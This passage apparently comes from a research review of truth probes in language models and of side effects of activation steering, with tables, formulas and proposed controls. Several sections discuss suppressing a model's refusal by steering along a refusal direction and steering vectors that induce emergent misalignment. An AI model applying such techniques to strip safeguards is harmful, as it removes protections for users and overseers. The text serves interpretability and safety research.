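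When Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations along their two main axes of variation, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups in the 13B and 70B models. However, the direction from false to true statements sometimes differed between datasets. In early layers of the 13B model, the directions for city statements and their negations were opposite. They were roughly perpendicular at layer 12 and aligned only in later layers. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were also opposite in the 13B model, but they aligned in the 70B model.

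Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models and earlier layers represent something like "close association", as between Beijing and China, while larger models and later layers represent a more general notion of truth. If so, training a probe on both statements and their negations should help it detect truth instead of association, because association would predict the wrong label for half of the data.

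They also ran two kinds of intervention. In the first, the model read two labelled examples and then had to judge "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They replaced one activation at a time with the activation from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. Swaps at the end of the statement, including at the full stop, strongly affected whether the model preferred "TRUE" or "FALSE". This shows which positions to examine, but Toronto is also more closely associated with Canada than Chicago is, so the swaps could have changed the model's representation of that association instead of its representation of truth.

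The second kind of intervention used directions found by probes. The simplest probe computes $\sigma(\theta \cdot x)$, where $x$ is the model's activation on a statement and $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$ is the mean activation on true statements minus the mean on false ones. Logistic regression can find a different direction because it tilts its boundary to cancel out other features that overlap with truth. This may help it classify statements, but it makes the direction a worse guide to how the model represents truth. Marks and Tegmark report that interventions could make the model treat false statements as true and vice versa, and that the difference-in-means direction influenced the output more than directions from other probes.

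### Do truth probes carry over?

Negated statements are the most informative test of a probe trained on affirmative statements. A perfect truth feature would have an AUC of 1 on them, a pure association feature 0, and a feature for common assertion near 0.5.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on six topics, including animals, chemical symbols and inventors. They used four kinds of probe and counted a topic as a success if the AUC was above 0.5.

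| Model | Successful topics, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

More capable models did better, and from Llama-2-13B-Chat onward, the choice of probe made little difference. Bao and colleagues conclude that earlier failures on negation came mainly from the models, not the probes. Size explains only part of the improvement, because Llama-3.1-8B did as well as the larger Llama-2-13B.

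The criterion for success is very lenient, since a probe with an AUC of 0.51 would pass and be useless. A pass or fail result also doesn't show how a probe failed. If Llama-2-7B had no relevant information, its AUCs should fall on both sides of 0.5, and the probability of failing on all six topics would be about 1 in 64 if the topics were independent. A feature for close association is a more likely explanation. Anyone repeating the test should report the AUC, along with the three effects from the previous set of four statements.

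As a control, Bao and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. On statements about animals, the AUC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The probes were therefore detecting something the model had learned, but what they detected could again be association.

Probes trained on single statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" in Llama-3.1-8B, though less well on "or" statements for three topics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the joined statements were all affirmative, and a feature that added up the strength of association within each half would also rank true combinations above false ones. Bao and colleagues also report that the probes transfer well to general-knowledge questions, where the probe judges an answer instead of a statement.

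*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance to the training text. It tests this by making statements look less like ordinary text, with changes such as increasing numbers of typos, negation, and "Yoda speak", which puts clauses in an unusual order ("Much to learn, you still have"). Reordering a statement doesn't change whether it is true, so a truth feature should respond the same way to both versions.

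If the probe's accuracy drops after such a change, the probe may have learned plausibility instead of truth, or the model may no longer understand the statement. Asking the model whether the altered statement is true helps to separate these explanations. If the model still answers correctly, the fault is in the probe. If the model also fails, its knowledge is brittle, and the feature may still track what the model believes.

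The two papers are compatible, because a probe can work on a new topic written in tidy sentences and still fail on text with many typos. Results for one kind of change do not predict results for another, so researchers who claim that a probe "generalises" should name the changes they tested.

There is also reason to expect some kind of truth feature in models that learn only to predict text, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on artificial data with this property. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps. Much later, it learned to separate true from false statements along a linear direction, which made its predictions of later tokens more accurate. They also found supporting evidence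 in pretrained language models.

If large models learn truth in this way, the feature might partly track whether the text comes from a reliable source, which would be a fifth candidate. One could test this by placing the same statement after several true statements and, separately, after several false ones. A feature for the truth of that statement should have the same value in both contexts, whereas a feature for reliable text should have a lower value after the false statements.

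### Steering one behaviour and measuring the others

If a truth feature passes all these tests, someone may want to use it to make a model more truthful. Steering a different feature may also change truthfulness as a side effect. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), the later version of a benchmark released in 2025 as *SteeringControl*, measured such side effects for several safety-related behaviours.

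The experiments used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The main experiments had five targets: suppressing refusal, reducing two kinds of hallucination and reducing two kinds of bias. One kind of hallucination contradicts the text the model was given, and the other adds unsupported claims. Suppressing refusal makes a model less safe, but testing this shows how easily someone could remove the safeguard.

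They compared five steering methods. Three (DIM, ACE and CAA) use difference-in-means, and the other two (PCA and LAT) use the main direction in which activations vary. DIM and ACE replace or remove part of the activation, while CAA, PCA and LAT add a vector to it.

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. Raising a score from 60% to 80% closes half of the gap to 100%, for an effectiveness of 0.5. Side effects go into a score called entanglement:

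$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{d \in P} (y'_d - y_d)^2}$$

Here $P$ is the set of tests for behaviours other than the target, and $y_d$ and $y'_d$ are the scores on test $d$ before and after steering. If there are two tests, and one score rises by 6 points while the other falls by 8, the entanglement is 7.1 points. Because the changes are squared, improvements count as much as harm. Siu and colleagues therefore also report the share of the total squared change that comes from harm, which in this example is 64/(36 + 64), or 64%.

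The table shows entanglement in percentage points, averaged over models and methods, with the harmful share in brackets.

| Behaviour measured | Steering refusal | Steering hallucination | Steering bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Hallucination | – | – | 2.2 (52%) |
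| Hallucination (when steering refusal) | 3.2 (72%) | – | – |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |

The table has two rows for hallucination, one for each of the other targets. Social behaviours include sycophancy and attempts to keep the user talking. Suppressing refusal affected them most, and nearly all of these side effects were harmful. Steering against hallucination also shifted political views, by up to 28 points to the left in one model and 25 points to the right in another. The table omits these shifts.

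Some of the smaller effects may be mostly noise. Each social behaviour has about 110 test prompts. If steering changed 25 answers at random, with each change equally likely to help or harm, the score would typically move by $\sqrt{25}/110$, or 4.5 points. That is about as large as the effects of steering hallucination and bias on social behaviours, but much smaller than the 12.9-point effect of steering refusal.

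It is unclear whether suppressing refusal makes models less truthful. Epistemic integrity combines TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with a test of whether the model distorts an opinion when asked to reword it. Only 30% of the squared change was harmful, so the improvements were larger overall, but the combined score does not show which test improved. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), an earlier study, found that suppressing refusal lowered TruthfulQA accuracy by 1.0 to 3.5 points in five large models and changed scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.5 points in either direction.

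That study points out that TruthfulQA includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. A change in a model's refusal behavior could therefore change its score without changing how it represents truth. Sets of four statements about cities would better measure any side effect on that representation, because they are far from the topics that models refuse.

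### Shared feature or general damage?

A side effect of steering does not by itself show that two concepts share a feature. The main rival explanation is that steering damaged the model in general, so that it did worse on anything sensitive to damage. Siu and colleagues mention a possibility related to shared features, that models pack many concepts into overlapping directions, but only as a hypothesis.

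Their reasoning scores changed by only about one point, which is evidence against severe damage. But the main reasoning tests require a single letter as the answer, while the tests of social behaviour use up to 64 tokens of free text, so damage that builds up over a long answer could affect only the social tests. On a separate test with long texts, Llama-3.1-8B scored 26% before steering, about what guessing among four options would give, so its score had little room to fall.

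Siu and colleagues also limited side effects by discarding steering settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled when they steered refusal or hallucination. Side effects therefore depend heavily on steering strength, so comparisons between vectors should hold the overall disturbance constant.

The control that best separates the two explanations is a random direction that disturbs the model equally:

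1. Add random vectors at the same layer and tokens as the real intervention.
2. Scale each one until it changes the next-token probabilities on ordinary text as much as the real intervention does.
3. Measure the same side effects, using the same kinds of answers.

Matching the random vectors to the real vector only in length isn't enough, because a model may be far more sensitive to some directions than to others. Suppose the real vector lowers truthfulness by 5 points. If the random vectors lower it by 4 to 6 points, general damage is enough to explain the drop. If they lower it by 0 to 1 point, the effect depends on the direction.

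Steering both ways provides a second check. Let $s(v)$ be the change in truthfulness after adding $v$, and $s(-v)$ the change after subtracting it. The part that reverses with the direction and the part that doesn't are

$$\frac{s(v) - s(-v)}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{s(v) + s(-v)}{2}.$$

If steering lowers truthfulness by 6 points in one direction and by 4 in the other, the part of the change that depends on direction is −1 and the part common to both directions is −5, so the effect looks mostly like damage. This check doesn't suit refusal, because steering towards it tends to make a model refuse everything.

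*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares steering vectors from models trained on insecure examples with vectors from models trained on secure ones, a more closely matched control than a random vector. Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour across many topics after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. The vectors from the insecure examples caused this behaviour in the original model at higher rates than the training itself, while those from the secure examples did not cause a comparable increase. Some of the harmful answers were fluent, so incoherence cannot fully explain the effect. This is good evidence that the vector's direction matters, but it doesn't show that insecure code and general harmfulness share one feature.

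A vector may also capture more than the concept it is named after. Researchers usually build a refusal vector by comparing harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers, so harmfulness and refusal always change together. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two by adding harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful ones that it answers.

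The usual direction had an average cosine of 0.70 with a reference direction for the same contrast, while the direction for refusing harmless requests had a cosine of only 0.39 with it. The paper concludes that the usual direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless requests. But a direction computed from harmful requests alone, refused minus answered, had a cosine of 0.68 with the reference. "Refusing harmful requests" therefore seems a better name than "refusal" or "harmfulness", unless the harmful requests that the model answered were also milder than those it refused. Either way, a side effect on moral judgement could come from the harmfulness in the vector.

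A side effect that survives the random control may still be specific to one vector. On Llama-3.1-8B, both PCA and CAA reduced unsupported claims, but PCA also reduced contradictions of the given text, while CAA increased them. If reducing unsupported claims had a fixed effect on contradictions, both methods should have changed contradictions in the same direction. Before concluding that two concepts share a feature, a researcher should look for another vector that changes the target equally well without the side effect. Finding one would show that a vector can change the first concept without changing the second.
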